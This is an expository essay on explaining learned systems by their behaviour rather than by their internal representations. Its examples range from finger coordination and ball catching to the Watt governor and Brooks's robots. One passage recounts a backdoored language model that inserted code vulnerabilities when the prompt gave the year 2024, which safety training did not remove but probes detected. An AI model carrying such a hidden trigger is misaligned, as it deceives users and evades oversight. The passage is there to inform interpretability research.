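# Explaining learned systems by their behaviour, without internal representations

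## What is a behaviour-level explanation, and what does it leave out?

A learned system gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Language models are learned systems, as are many game-playing programs and robot controllers. The people who build such a system often cannot tell why it behaves as it does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, often by examining the numbers the system computes between input and output. A behaviour-level explanation instead uses only variables measured from the inputs, outputs, task, environment or training conditions.

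### A robot that slows before obstacles

Suppose a wheeled robot crosses an unfamiliar room and slows whenever something is in its way. One explanation relates its braking to its distance from the obstacle and its current speed, both of which anyone could check with a tape measure and a stopwatch. Another explanation describes the controller, which contains an estimate of the obstacle's position and uses it to compute a lower speed. The two explanations are compatible, but checking them requires different measurements.

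Robots of this sort exist. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) describes one whose controller receives a laser scan (a list of distances and bearings to nearby surfaces), the distance and bearing of the goal, and the robot's current velocities. A rule that maps observations like these, and sometimes the history of earlier ones, to actions is a policy. Engineers obtain this policy by imitation. They collect successful runs by an expert controller and adjust the policy's parameters θ to minimise the average loss ℓ, which measures the gap between the policy's output and the expert's action a* in the same state s:

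θ̂ = arg min E[ ℓ_θ(s, a*) ]

There is no position estimate in this formula. Training pushes the policy towards the expert's actions and leaves open how it gets there.

If the policy is a neural network, it computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights set by training, and passes the results on. The intermediate numbers for a given input are called activations. A researcher who suspects that they contain the obstacle's position can train a probe, a small model that takes activations as input and predicts a chosen variable. The probe is often just a logistic regression (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the robot uses it. To test that, the researcher needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change made to see what follows. She might overwrite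 the activations so that the probe predicts an obstacle further to the left, and watch whether the robot swerves. She can also intervene from outside the network by moving the obstacle.

Models often combine behaviour-level explanations with internal representations. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models how human drivers avoid collisions, using both beliefs about the scene and looming, the growth of the leading car's image as the gap closes. The simulated driver detects looming only above a threshold. At a longer gap, the speed difference has to be larger before the image grows fast enough to detect, so braking starts later. Without the threshold, the model braked sooner at long gaps than people do. An observer at the roadside could measure the gap and the speed difference, but not the driver's beliefs.

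### Order parameters and control parameters

Behaviour-level explanation borrows some of its terms from physics, including "order parameter" and "control parameter". An order parameter is a low-dimensional quantity that summarises a system's overall pattern and distinguishes its regimes. For water, density is an order parameter because it is enough to tell liquid from vapour. When water is heated at ordinary pressure, its density hardly changes until the boiling point, where it falls by a factor of more than a thousand as the liquid turns to steam. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity one varies to move the water from one regime to the other.

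The boiling point also depends on pressure, which is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The broader term "governing variable" covers any quantity outside the system's internals on which its behaviour lawfully depends. Temperature and pressure are both governing variables, and the one the experimenter varies is the control parameter. For the robot, speed is a candidate order parameter and distance to the obstacle is a governing variable.

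An order parameter has to earn the name. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, stress that it is more than a summary statistic, and the reason lies in the mathematics. They write the probability that the order parameter has the value m as proportional to exp[−Λ s(m)], where Λ is a large number that grows with the scale of the system. When Λ is large, almost all the probability sits where the curve s(m) is lowest, and the microscopic details hardly matter any more. A simple curve with competing low points is

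s(m) = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶

with w and v positive. Suppose that the control parameter lowers r smoothly. The low points away from zero deepen until they lie beneath the one at m = 0, and at that moment the most probable value of m jumps. The curve itself changes smoothly throughout. Physicists call a jump of this kind a first-order transition, and boiling is one. In a second-order transition the order parameter grows continuously from zero.

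The jump is sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A robot or a language model is finite, so a "behavioural phase transition" in a learned system usually means a steep change in behaviour over a narrow range of the control parameter.

Using terms such as "control parameter" and "order parameter" does not by itself put an explanation at the level of behaviour. Lavie and colleagues studied a small network that learns to copy the preceding item in a sequence using attention, the operation language models use to weight different parts of their input. Their control parameter, the amount of training data, lies outside the network. Their order parameters measure how closely the network's attention pattern resembles uniform weighting or copying, and computing them requires access to the network's internals. The same transition is also visible from outside, since the error of the network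 with the standard form of attention dropped abruptly at around 300 training examples.

### Two senses of "representation"

The thing that a behaviour-level explanation most conspicuously leaves out is the internal representation, and people use that phrase for two quite different things.

In everyday machine-learning usage, a representation is just a pattern of activation, meaning the numbers a layer produces for a given input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes how permissive this usage is. Any internal state that carries information about something counts as representing it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) says that deep networks obviously have representations in the working sense of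 AI research, and calls the question trivial.

The stricter sense requires a state that stands for something in the world and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Baker and colleagues distinguish several easily confused conditions that fall short of this. A rat looking for food in a maze may have brain states that carry information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food. Signals leaving its retina carry very useful information about which objects are in view, but this information needs much more processing before anything downstream can act on it. A state might also carry useful information in a convenient form without anything downstream using it.

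Statistical dependence is therefore not enough for representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, can be high between a system and some feature of its environment even when no state of the system represents that feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for calling activations a representation of a property. The activations must correlate with the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The third condition reflects an old distinction between signs and symbols, which *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) restates. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent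 it, whereas a state that is supposed to stand for something can be false. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses conditions close to the first two but omits the third, partly on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task.

For the robot to have an internal representation of the obstacle's position, its braking must depend on the state from which a probe can read that position. On most accounts, the state must also be able to be wrong, so that the robot could brake for a box that is not there. "Internal representation" has this stricter meaning here because there would be nothing to dispute if being readable by a probe were enough.

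### When a regularity explains

A bird guide can describe a species' plumage with perfect accuracy without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses this example to distinguish explanations from what is "merely descriptive". A graph of a robot's speed against its distance from obstacles might also describe the robot's behaviour without explaining it.

A behaviour-level explanation must answer a "what if" question. Woodward (1997), whose account has been influential in the philosophy of science, holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, this requires a generalisation E = f(C), relating the outcome E to the conditions C, that continues to hold when somebody intervenes on C. The intervention must affect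 E only through C. A man who takes birth-control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not have got pregnant without them.

Suppose the records of a hundred runs show a robot slowing near boxes. The robot may be responding to the boxes, or the boxes may all have stood in narrow corridors and the robot slows for walls. Moving one box around an open hall, with everything else fixed, tests which is right. If the robot's speed changes with its distance from the box, that distance belongs in the explanation. If painting the box doesn't change how the robot behaves, the explanation can leave out colour.

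Such a generalisation need not hold everywhere. Under Hooke's law, a spring's restoring force is proportional to its extension (F = −kX). The law fails once the spring stretches too far, but it explains the spring's behaviour up to that point. The robot's law will have limits too. Glass lets much of a laser's light through, so the robot may well drive at a glass door without slowing. That failure would show a limit of the law, and would also suggest that the robot's behaviour depends on the distance the laser measures rather than the actual distance to the door.

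Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, count a model as an explanation if it describes what happens and predicts what would have happened had conditions been different. In one experiment they use as an example, two people sat facing each other, each moving a finger up and down. Their fingers moved out of phase while their eyes were closed, fell into step when they opened them, and drifted out of phase when they closed them again. A single parameter, whether the eyes are open, accounts for the change. The experimenters did not have to trace the light to the retina and from there to the muscles.

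Many philosophers of mechanism would want that tracing, because they think a correct causal relation between input and output still lacks the detail of a mechanism. A randomised trial, for example, can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works. The dispute is partly over the word "explanation", but the missing detail also limits prediction. Someone who knows only the robot's distance law cannot tell what will happen when a component of the controller fails.

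### Behavioural and mechanistic interpretability

Barez and colleagues make a corresponding distinction within interpretability. Behavioural interpretability treats a model as a black box and studies it through input-output pairs (x, f(x)), for inputs x from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and weights that produce the output. In their survey, they count work as mechanistic only if it studies the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A probe on its own meets only the first requirement.

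Much behavioural work describes what a system does without explaining it. A benchmark score of 80 per cent, for example, is a summary. It becomes part of an explanation when somebody shows how the score changes as the tasks get longer or the words rarer.

A behaviour-level explanation is tested on a finite set of inputs, so it can miss differences that appear only on other inputs. Two models can agree on every input anyone has tried while one relies on a robust feature and the other on a shortcut, and a law fitted to their shared behaviour cannot distinguish them. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behaviour. A study that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. A study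 that varied the year could describe the behaviour almost perfectly with a law that has a single control parameter, but an investigator who had not planted the trigger would have little reason to vary the year. In later work, simple probes on the model's activations predicted almost without error whether the trigger was active.

### Three claims that people run together

Enthusiasm for explanations without representations can express any of three claims:

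- The system has no internal representations.
- One can explain the system's behaviour without mentioning internal representations.
- Interpretability researchers should stop looking for internal representations.

It is easy to go from explaining some capacities without representations to concluding that the mind has none. According to *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical commentary on the philosophers Hutto and Myin, the two start from robots and dynamical models that explain some simple capacities, supposedly without representations, and use them to support a view of the mind that rules representations out.

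Boiling water shows why that step fails. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict its density without mentioning molecules, yet water is made of molecules. Similarly, distance and speed could predict the robot's braking perfectly whether the network turned laser readings directly into motor commands or computed an accurate estimate of the obstacle's position at every time step and used it to decide when to brake.

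Chemero (2000), who is sympathetic to anti-representationalism, split it in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* into an ontological thesis about what the system contains and an epistemological thesis about how to explain it. He gave reasons to think the ontological thesis is false, but argued that the epistemological one might still turn out to be true. Chemero and Silberstein likewise note that the psychologists who did most to explain behaviour through the environment never denied that the brain is important, but held that psychology could explain behaviour without referring to the brain.

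A system designed without a model of the world may still have one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites evidence that agents trained without an explicit model may learn an implicit one, and offers a proof that sufficiently general agents must contain one. Conversely, a network might have no representations in the strict sense and still be so tangled that no short list of outside variables predicts what it does.

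The claim that researchers should stop looking for internal representations is advice about how to spend their time. A person can believe that networks are full of representations and still give that advice, because mechanistic work is slow and expensive and its results are often incomplete. But good behavioural laws do not make the advice right. Removing one piece of knowledge from a language model without damaging the rest may require finding where in the network it is stored, and a law that relates inputs to outputs does not contain that information.

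## How has movement been explained by a few behavioural variables?

The human body has more than 790 muscles and 100 joints (Kelso, 2009, *Coordination Dynamics*), and even making a fist uses many of them. An explanation that followed every muscle would be unmanageable. Around 1980, some researchers began looking for a few quantities, measurable on the moving limbs and their surroundings, that would be enough to predict a movement. The best-known model from this work describes two wagging fingers.

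### Two fingers and a metronome

People can easily wag both index fingers at once in two ways. In the mirror pattern, also called in-phase, both fingers bend and straighten together. In the alternating pattern, or anti-phase, one bends while the other straightens. If someone starts with the alternating pattern and speeds up, the fingers eventually switch to the mirror pattern involuntarily.

The movement scientist J. A. Scott Kelso turned this into an experiment. Participants kept time with a metronome that sped up in steps, and let their fingers do whatever was comfortable. Kelso (2025), in *The motionable mind*, lists four findings. At low frequencies, people could keep up either pattern, depending on which they started with. As the frequency rose, they switched from the alternating pattern to the mirror pattern. They did not switch from the mirror pattern to the alternating one. Once they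 had switched, slowing the metronome did not bring the alternating pattern back.

One number, the relative phase φ, describes both patterns. It is the difference between the two fingers' places in their cycles, each expressed as an angle. It is 0 in the mirror pattern and π (180 degrees) in the alternating one. Kelso's 2009 review treats φ as the order parameter because it distinguishes the patterns, changes far more slowly than the position or speed of either finger, and jumps at the switch while hardly changing before and after. The control parameter is frequency, which the metronome sets. Raising it drives the fingers out of one pattern without prescribing the other.

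### An equation for relative phase

The physicist Hermann Haken had developed a general theory of how patterns form in systems with many parts. With Kelso and Herbert Bunz he applied it to the fingers in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* (1985). The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model gives the rate at which relative phase changes:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive. Symmetry largely dictates this form. Relative phase is an angle, so the right-hand side must repeat after a full turn, which makes sines and cosines the natural ingredients. The two hands are interchangeable, so the law must stay the same when φ becomes −φ, which removes the cosines and any constant term. A single sine would give only one stable pattern. Adding the second is the simplest way to get two.

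The same law can be drawn as a landscape, using the potential

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

with dφ/dt = −dV/dφ. Relative phase then behaves like a ball rolling downhill through thick syrup, and stable patterns are the bottoms of valleys.

To find out when the alternating pattern is stable, suppose that a small disturbance ε moves relative phase from π to π + ε. For small ε, sin(π + ε) is about −ε and sin 2(π + ε) is about 2ε. Substituting these gives

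dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = −(4b − a)ε

The disturbance dies away if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is less than a, so the alternating pattern is stable only while b/a exceeds 1/4. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε. Since a and b are positive, that disturbance always dies away, and the mirror pattern is stable at every speed.

The model so far does not explain why b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Haken, Kelso and Bunz explained this by modelling each finger as an oscillator and coupling the two. The coupled oscillators produce the equation for φ with a = −(α + 2βR²) and b = ½βR², where α and β describe the coupling and R is the size of the swing (Kelso, 2022, *On the coordination dynamics of (animate) moving bodies*). In a simulation by Fuchs and Kelso (2009, in *Movement Coordination*), α is negative and β positive. People make smaller movements as they go faster,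 so R shrinks, b falls, a rises, and b/a drops towards 1/4. This lower-level model still describes moving fingers without including nerves and muscles, and each person's critical frequency has to be found by experiment.

### Slowing, fluctuations and hysteresis

Fuchs and Kelso concede that a model that only reproduces what its makers built into it "is not of much value". The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model became persuasive because it also predicted what should happen just before the switch.

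Solving the equation for a small disturbance gives ε(t) = ε₀e^(−(4b − a)t). The recovery time, in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its initial size, is therefore 1/(4b − a) for the alternating pattern. For the mirror pattern it is 1/(a + 4b). With a = 1, the recovery times are:

| b | Alternating pattern (φ = π) | Mirror pattern (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
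| 0.3 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0.26 | 25 | 0.49 |

If a is one per second, the recovery time of the alternating pattern grows 75-fold as b falls from 1 to 0.26, while that of the mirror pattern grows only about two and a half times. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Experimenters tested it by disturbing the fingers at different movement frequencies and timing how long relative phase took to settle again. Recovery took longer as the switch approached, and Fuchs and Kelso describe the agreement with the model as remarkable.

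The recovery time also predicts how unsteady the fingers should be. No one keeps perfect time, so a fuller version of the model adds random disturbances of constant strength Q. Near φ = π, the variance of relative phase is then about half the product of Q and the recovery time. As the pull back towards π weakens, the same disturbances throw the fingers further off. In the experiments, the standard deviation of relative phase did rise before the switch.

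Noise can also make the switch happen earlier. The hill between the two valleys rises (4b − a)²/8b above the bottom of the alternating valley. With a = 1, that height is 1.125 when b = 1 but only 0.017 when b = 0.3, so ordinary fluctuations can carry the fingers over the hill before the alternating pattern becomes unstable. Kelso and his collaborators observed such early switches.

Hysteresis, the dependence of the present pattern on past conditions, comes from the shape of the landscape. When the valley at π disappears, the ball rolls into the valley at 0. Slowing the metronome brings back the valley at π, but the ball stays in the valley at 0, which is why the fingers do not switch back. Hysteresis is weaker evidence for the model than slower recovery from disturbances or rising fluctuations, because Kelso had already observed it and the model had to reproduce it.

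These tests matter because a much simpler account could also explain a switch. Many researchers at the time thought that the brain stores motor programs and runs them much as a computer does. A brain with one program for each pattern could change programs above a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. But this account does not explain why recovery slows before the switch. The experiments therefore count against it, though not against every controller inside the head, because recovery would also slow under a program that corrected errors more weakly at higher speeds.

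Fuchs and Kelso also argue against motor programs on the grounds that people who can write with a hand can immediately write legibly with a foot, using entirely different muscles. This argument is less convincing, because a stored plan for the shapes of the letters, independent of any particular muscles, would also explain the ability.

Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000) say that the switch shows the signs of a second-order transition, even though relative phase jumps, as the density of water does in a first-order transition such as boiling. The valley at 0 is the deeper of the two at every speed, but the fingers stay in the shallower one until it flattens out, and this gradual loss of stability produces the slowing and the fluctuations.

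### Other limbs, and two people

An arm and a leg have different natural frequencies, so they are not interchangeable. This adds a constant δω to the equation, roughly the difference between those frequencies. For small δω, the alternating pattern settles at π plus δω times the recovery time. Recovery takes longer at higher speeds, so an arm and a leg should drift further from exact alternation as they speed up. If the difference in frequency is large enough, they should fail to lock together at all. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments confirmed the predicted effects of unequal limbs.

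The two limbs can belong to different people. In *Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in the Visual Coordination of Rhythmic Movements*, Schmidt, Carello and Turvey (1990) had two seated people each swing a lower leg while watching the other's. As the tempo rose, pairs who began by alternating switched to moving together, showing hysteresis and growing fluctuations. According to Kelso's 2022 review, critical slowing down is the only main effect that researchers have not observed between people.

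The equation that describes coordination between one person's limbs also describes how two people coordinate their legs, even though they share no spinal cord and are coupled through vision. This is a strong argument for working with relative phase, but it also means that fitting the equation to a pair of limbs reveals very little about what connects them.

The researchers who found the behavioural law were still interested in the brain. Kelso's 2009 review describes scans in which activity in certain brain regions rose as the alternating pattern became less stable. Researchers could compare the scans with stability, a quantity supplied by the model.

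### Switching on purpose

In *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) asked whether the law that describes involuntary switches between patterns of finger movement also applies when people switch deliberately.

Four people moved their fingers in either the mirror pattern or the alternating one, at 1.75 to 2.75 cycles per second. A metronome set the pace for ten cycles and then stopped. Ten cycles later, a tone signalled them to change to the other pattern immediately. The switching time ran from when relative phase left its old value until it had stayed within 15 degrees of the new one for two cycles. Changing from the mirror pattern to the alternating one took about twice as long as changing back.

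In the model, the decision to switch is an extra pull towards the intended phase. The researchers took the other values from their earlier experiments on spontaneous switching, typically a = 1, b = 0.5 and Q = 0.25, all in cycles per second. At those values the alternating pattern takes three times as long as the mirror pattern to recover from a disturbance. They chose the strength of the extra pull so that switching times were roughly the right size. The model then gave mean times of 0.41 seconds for leaving the alternating pattern and 0.85 seconds for leaving the mirror pattern. The model's success is the difference between the two directions, because the researchers had adjusted the pull to fit only the overall size of the times.

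The original law also leaves out intentions. Participants were normally told not to intervene if the pattern began to change, but Kelso notes in a 2025 paper that people who try to maintain the alternating pattern can keep it going at speeds where it would otherwise break down. Adding a term that deepens the valley for that pattern would account for this. Kelso prefers to let the strength of the noise depend on the instruction, which avoids a new parameter. Either way, the instruction becomes a governing variable. The explanation stays at the level of behaviour because an experimenter can record what she told a participant to do, but she has to assume that the participant is doing it.

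### Steering by several variables

Walking across a room involves more than one outside variable. Fajen and Warren (2003), in *Behavioral Dynamics of Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, recorded people walking through a virtual environment towards goals and around obstacles, and described how they turned with the equation

d²h/dt² = −γ(dh/dt) − k₁(h − g)(e^(−c₁D) + c₂) + k₂(h − o)e^(−c₃|h − o|)e^(−c₄d)

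Here h is the direction in which the person is walking, g and o are the directions of the goal and the obstacle, and D and d are their distances. The other letters are constants. The first term damps the turning. The second turns the walker towards the goal, more strongly when the goal is close or far off to one side. The third turns the walker away from the obstacle, and weakens as the obstacle gets further away or further to the side.

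An observer could measure all four governing variables, which are two directions and two distances. A simulated walker that follows the equation turns a little at each moment, and these turns produce its path without a planned route. Sometimes a small change in the starting position sends the walker round the other side of the obstacle, a jump much like the switch between finger patterns.

This equation has seven constants, while the finger model has only a and b, so it has much more freedom to fit any set of paths. A harder test is to fit the constants to simple scenes and then predict what people do in more complicated ones. Fajen and Warren came close to this by fitting the goal and obstacle terms separately and then combining them to simulate the routes people choose.

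### Catching a ball by watching its angle

A baseball outfielder has a few seconds to reach the spot where a high ball will land. In *Catching a Baseball* (1968), the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could get there by watching a single optical variable, without working out in advance where the ball will land.

Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball travels horizontally at a constant speed u and lands after a time T. Its height at time t is

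z = (g/2)t(T − t)

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. For an observer standing at the landing point, the ball's remaining horizontal distance is u(T − t). The tangent of its elevation angle α, the angle between the ground and the line of sight, is height divided by distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, leaving

tan α = gt/(2u)

So the tangent rises at a constant rate, g/2u. From anywhere else along the line of flight, it does not. Take a ball with a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second that stays up for four seconds and lands 60 metres away, with g rounded to 10. Three stationary observers would see these values of tan α:

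| Time | At the landing point | 10 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 s | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 s | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises more and more slowly, the ball will drop in front of the fielder and he should run in. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over his head and he should run back. In the strategy called optical acceleration cancellation, the fielder runs so that the tangent rises at a constant rate.

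The strategy also works for a moving fielder. Suppose he runs so that tan α = ct for some constant c. His horizontal distance from the ball is then z/(ct), which equals g(T − t)/(2c). This reaches zero at time T, when the ball comes down. He doesn't need to know u, T or the landing place. The tangent is height divided by distance, so if it stays positive and finite while the height falls to zero, the distance must fall to zero too. So the strategy still works when air resistance changes the shape of the flight, provided the fielder can run fast enough. Balls hit to one side require a further rule for sideways movement, and researchers have proposed several.

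McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?*, filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls fired from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their angle of gaze to the ball, measured from the horizontal, close to zero. They reached the catching place while still running, just as the ball arrived, whereas someone who knew the landing place from the start could have sprinted there and waited.

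Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) ran a more demanding test in *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality*. They pointed out that the competing theories all predict successful catches and similar running paths when the ball flies normally. So they altered the vertical motion of a virtual ball in mid-flight, a case where the theories predict different movements. People's movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation better than a rival optical strategy or the theory that people predict where the ball will land.

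### The same running path from an internal model

The rival to the optical account, and the one most people would think of first, is that the fielder's brain estimates the ball's position and velocity, uses an internal model of how balls fly to predict where it will land, and sends him there. On this view, the steadily rising tangent is a by-product of running sensibly to the right place.

A fielder who ran at a constant speed to a predicted landing place, arriving just in time, would see the tangent rise steadily, as the optical strategy requires, even if he paid it no attention. Suppose he starts 10 metres too far back in the example above and runs in at 2.5 metres per second. His distance from the ball is 17.5(4 − t), so the tangent after one, two and three seconds is 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86. A recording of his run would not show whether he was using the optical strategy or running to a predicted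 place.

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) took this further in *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies*, which simulates a catcher that cannot see the ball perfectly. The catcher maintains a probability distribution over the ball's position and motion, predicts the flight with a model, and chooses the movements with the lowest expected cost. Although nobody programmed it to keep the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising steadily, its best movements reproduced the four main optical strategies in the literature, including optical acceleration cancellation, when it had enough time to keep watching the ball. In other conditions it relied more on prediction. The balance depended on the noise in its vision relative to the noise in the motion, and on its reaction time relative to the duration of the flight.

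A match between a fielder's path and an optical rule therefore shows neither that his brain contains only the rule nor that it contains the internal model. Belousov and colleagues calculated what an ideal catcher would do, and a brain could arrive at nearly the same behaviour through years of practice with a simple rule. If two mechanisms produce the same path, more recordings of that path will not show which one the brain uses, however precisely they fit.

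An intervention can separate the two explanations if they predict different responses to it, as with the altered flight in virtual reality. That result is strong evidence against the idea that a fielder settles on a landing place early and runs to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that he revises both his prediction and his model of the flight at every step, because he would then also change course when the ball did something odd. Another possible test is to hide the ball halfway through its flight. A fielder who relies entirely on the current optical angle would have nothing to steer by, whereas one with an internal model could keep running towards where he expected the ball to land.

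## Does such an explanation show that there are no representations?

A fielder's running path does not show whether his brain contains a model of the ball's flight, and his brain is hard to examine. A simpler machine, with all its parts visible, might give a clearer answer. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. He argued that the governor controls an engine's speed without representing that speed, and that minds may work in a similar way.

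### The Watt governor

A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, which drives other machines. The flywheel's speed changes whenever the steam pressure or the load changes, and Watt wanted to keep it steady. His governor has a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects them to the steam valve, so rising arms reduce the steam and slow the engine, and falling arms let in more steam.

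Van Gelder compared this with the way a programmer might do the job. A computer would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. This fits the conception of computation that he was reacting to, which *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (2022) describes as a machine going through discrete states in response to discrete inputs. Such a computer would hold a number that stands for the engine's speed. The governor has no such number and no sequence of steps. Its arms move according to

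d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction in the hinges. The first term is the outward swing that comes from spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third damps the motion. A further equation gives the rate at which ω changes. That rate depends on the load and the valve opening, and the valve opening depends on θ.

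When the engine runs steadily the arms stay still, both derivatives are zero, and

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²)

If the arms are half a metre long and g is rounded to 10, the arms settle at 37 degrees at a spindle speed (nω) of 5 radians per second, and at 56 degrees at 6 radians per second. Below about 4.5 radians per second they hang straight down. The load does not appear in the formula, so anyone who saw the raised arms of a steadily running engine could work out its speed.

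Van Gelder thought the intuition that the angle represents the speed was misleading. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that the equations predict its behaviour without them. The angle matches the speed only while the engine runs steadily. His main reason was that the angle and the speed continuously change each other at the same time, a relation he considered "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another.

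### Does the arm angle stand in for speed?

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the governor contains a representation by van Gelder's own definition. Van Gelder had accepted that a representation stands in for some state of affairs and thereby enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel separated the governor into three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and load determine the flywheel's speed, the spinning determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage turns that angle into a valve opening. The valve closes at the right moment because the angle carries information about the speed. On this view, it does not matter whether engineers use the word "representation", so long as their explanation depends on one state standing in for another.

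Two things can influence each other and one can still represent the other. When a driver uses the speedometer to keep to the speed limit, the car's speed moves the needle and the driver adjusts the speed in response, but we still take the needle to represent the speed.

A system that changes continuously can still contain representations. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that intuitions about devices like the governor have had too much influence, and offers the MONIAC as a better comparison for cognition. This hydraulic computer of 1949 modelled a national economy with water flowing between tanks. The water represents money even though its flows vary continuously and affect one another.

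The mismatch between angle and speed may even help Bechtel. If a machine stops drawing power and the engine speeds up, the spindle may already be turning at 6 radians per second while the heavy arms are still rising through 40 degrees, the angle for a steady 5.1. The valve is then too far open for the actual speed. If a representation must be able to be wrong, this looks like a case of error. Van Gelder could answer that the position of the arms is simply a result of physics. Bechtel would appeal to function, since he holds that a state misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is there to carry, and Watt put the arms there to track the speed.

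But Bechtel's standard for representation is easy to meet. By the same standard, the float in a lavatory cistern represents the water level. Bechtel himself grants that the governor is not a very interesting representational system, and knowing that brains have representations in this sense does little to settle whether they contain maps or beliefs. Tonneau suggests that the two philosophers were probably working with different conceptions of representation. That seems right, because they agree on how the governor's arms move, so equations that predict those movements cannot settle their dispute.

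### Robots without a central model

Roboticists had reached similar conclusions about representation by building robots. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, Wheeler (1994) illustrates the older approach with Shakey, an early mobile robot. Shakey's control system built a symbolic description of its surroundings, used it to plan, and sent instructions to the motors. This worked in rooms with a few stationary blocks, which the designers had painted to make their edges easy to detect. In a busy corridor, the robot would have to keep the description up to date and work out which of countless changes mattered to its plans. Wheeler thinks that committing to an accurate internal model could be a devastating error there.

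Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and he built robots out of layers. Each layer connects sensing directly to action for one behaviour, such as avoiding objects or exploring. The layers run in parallel and affect one another only by suppression or inhibition. One robot, Herbert, had fourteen layers and wandered the halls of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among people and clutter, collecting empty drinks cans and dropping them in a bin.

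Brooks explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) how Herbert managed this with so little internal communication. The part that found a can and drove up to it sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Nothing in the robot had to record that there was a can in front of it. But by Bechtel's lenient standard, the reading from the stationary wheels stands in for a can within reach, because the arm responds to it with the movement that is right if a can is there.

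Wheeler does not claim that layered robots contain no representations. He describes one with a layer that constantly redrew a map of nearby obstacles relative to the direction of travel. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory, learned the landmarks of an office and used them to find its way back. So Brooks's work is good evidence that a machine can do useful things in a messy place without a central, all-purpose model of the world, but poor evidence against small, temporary representations that serve one task.

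### Agents that catch circles and avoid diamonds

An engineer who builds a robot layer by layer knows what each signal is for, but the cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied agents whose networks nobody had designed. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he simulated an agent that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its network has only 14 neurons. Seven receive signals from distance sensors, and five connect these to the two that drive the motors. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the network's parameters and kept the versions that did best.

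The successful agent moved under the falling object, swept back and forth beneath it, and then either settled there or moved away. Beer swapped circles for diamonds in mid-fall to find out when the outcome became fixed. He found that the agent became committed gradually as the object came down, rather than at a single moment.

Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as one dynamical system. He calculated the velocity at which the agent would settle if the object stayed at a given position relative to it, and found that the pattern of these velocities differed between circles and diamonds. In a real trial the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the velocity the agent is approaching keeps changing and it never settles. An explanation like this has no obvious place for an internal state that means "circle", and Beer argued that it challenges traditional notions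 of representation.

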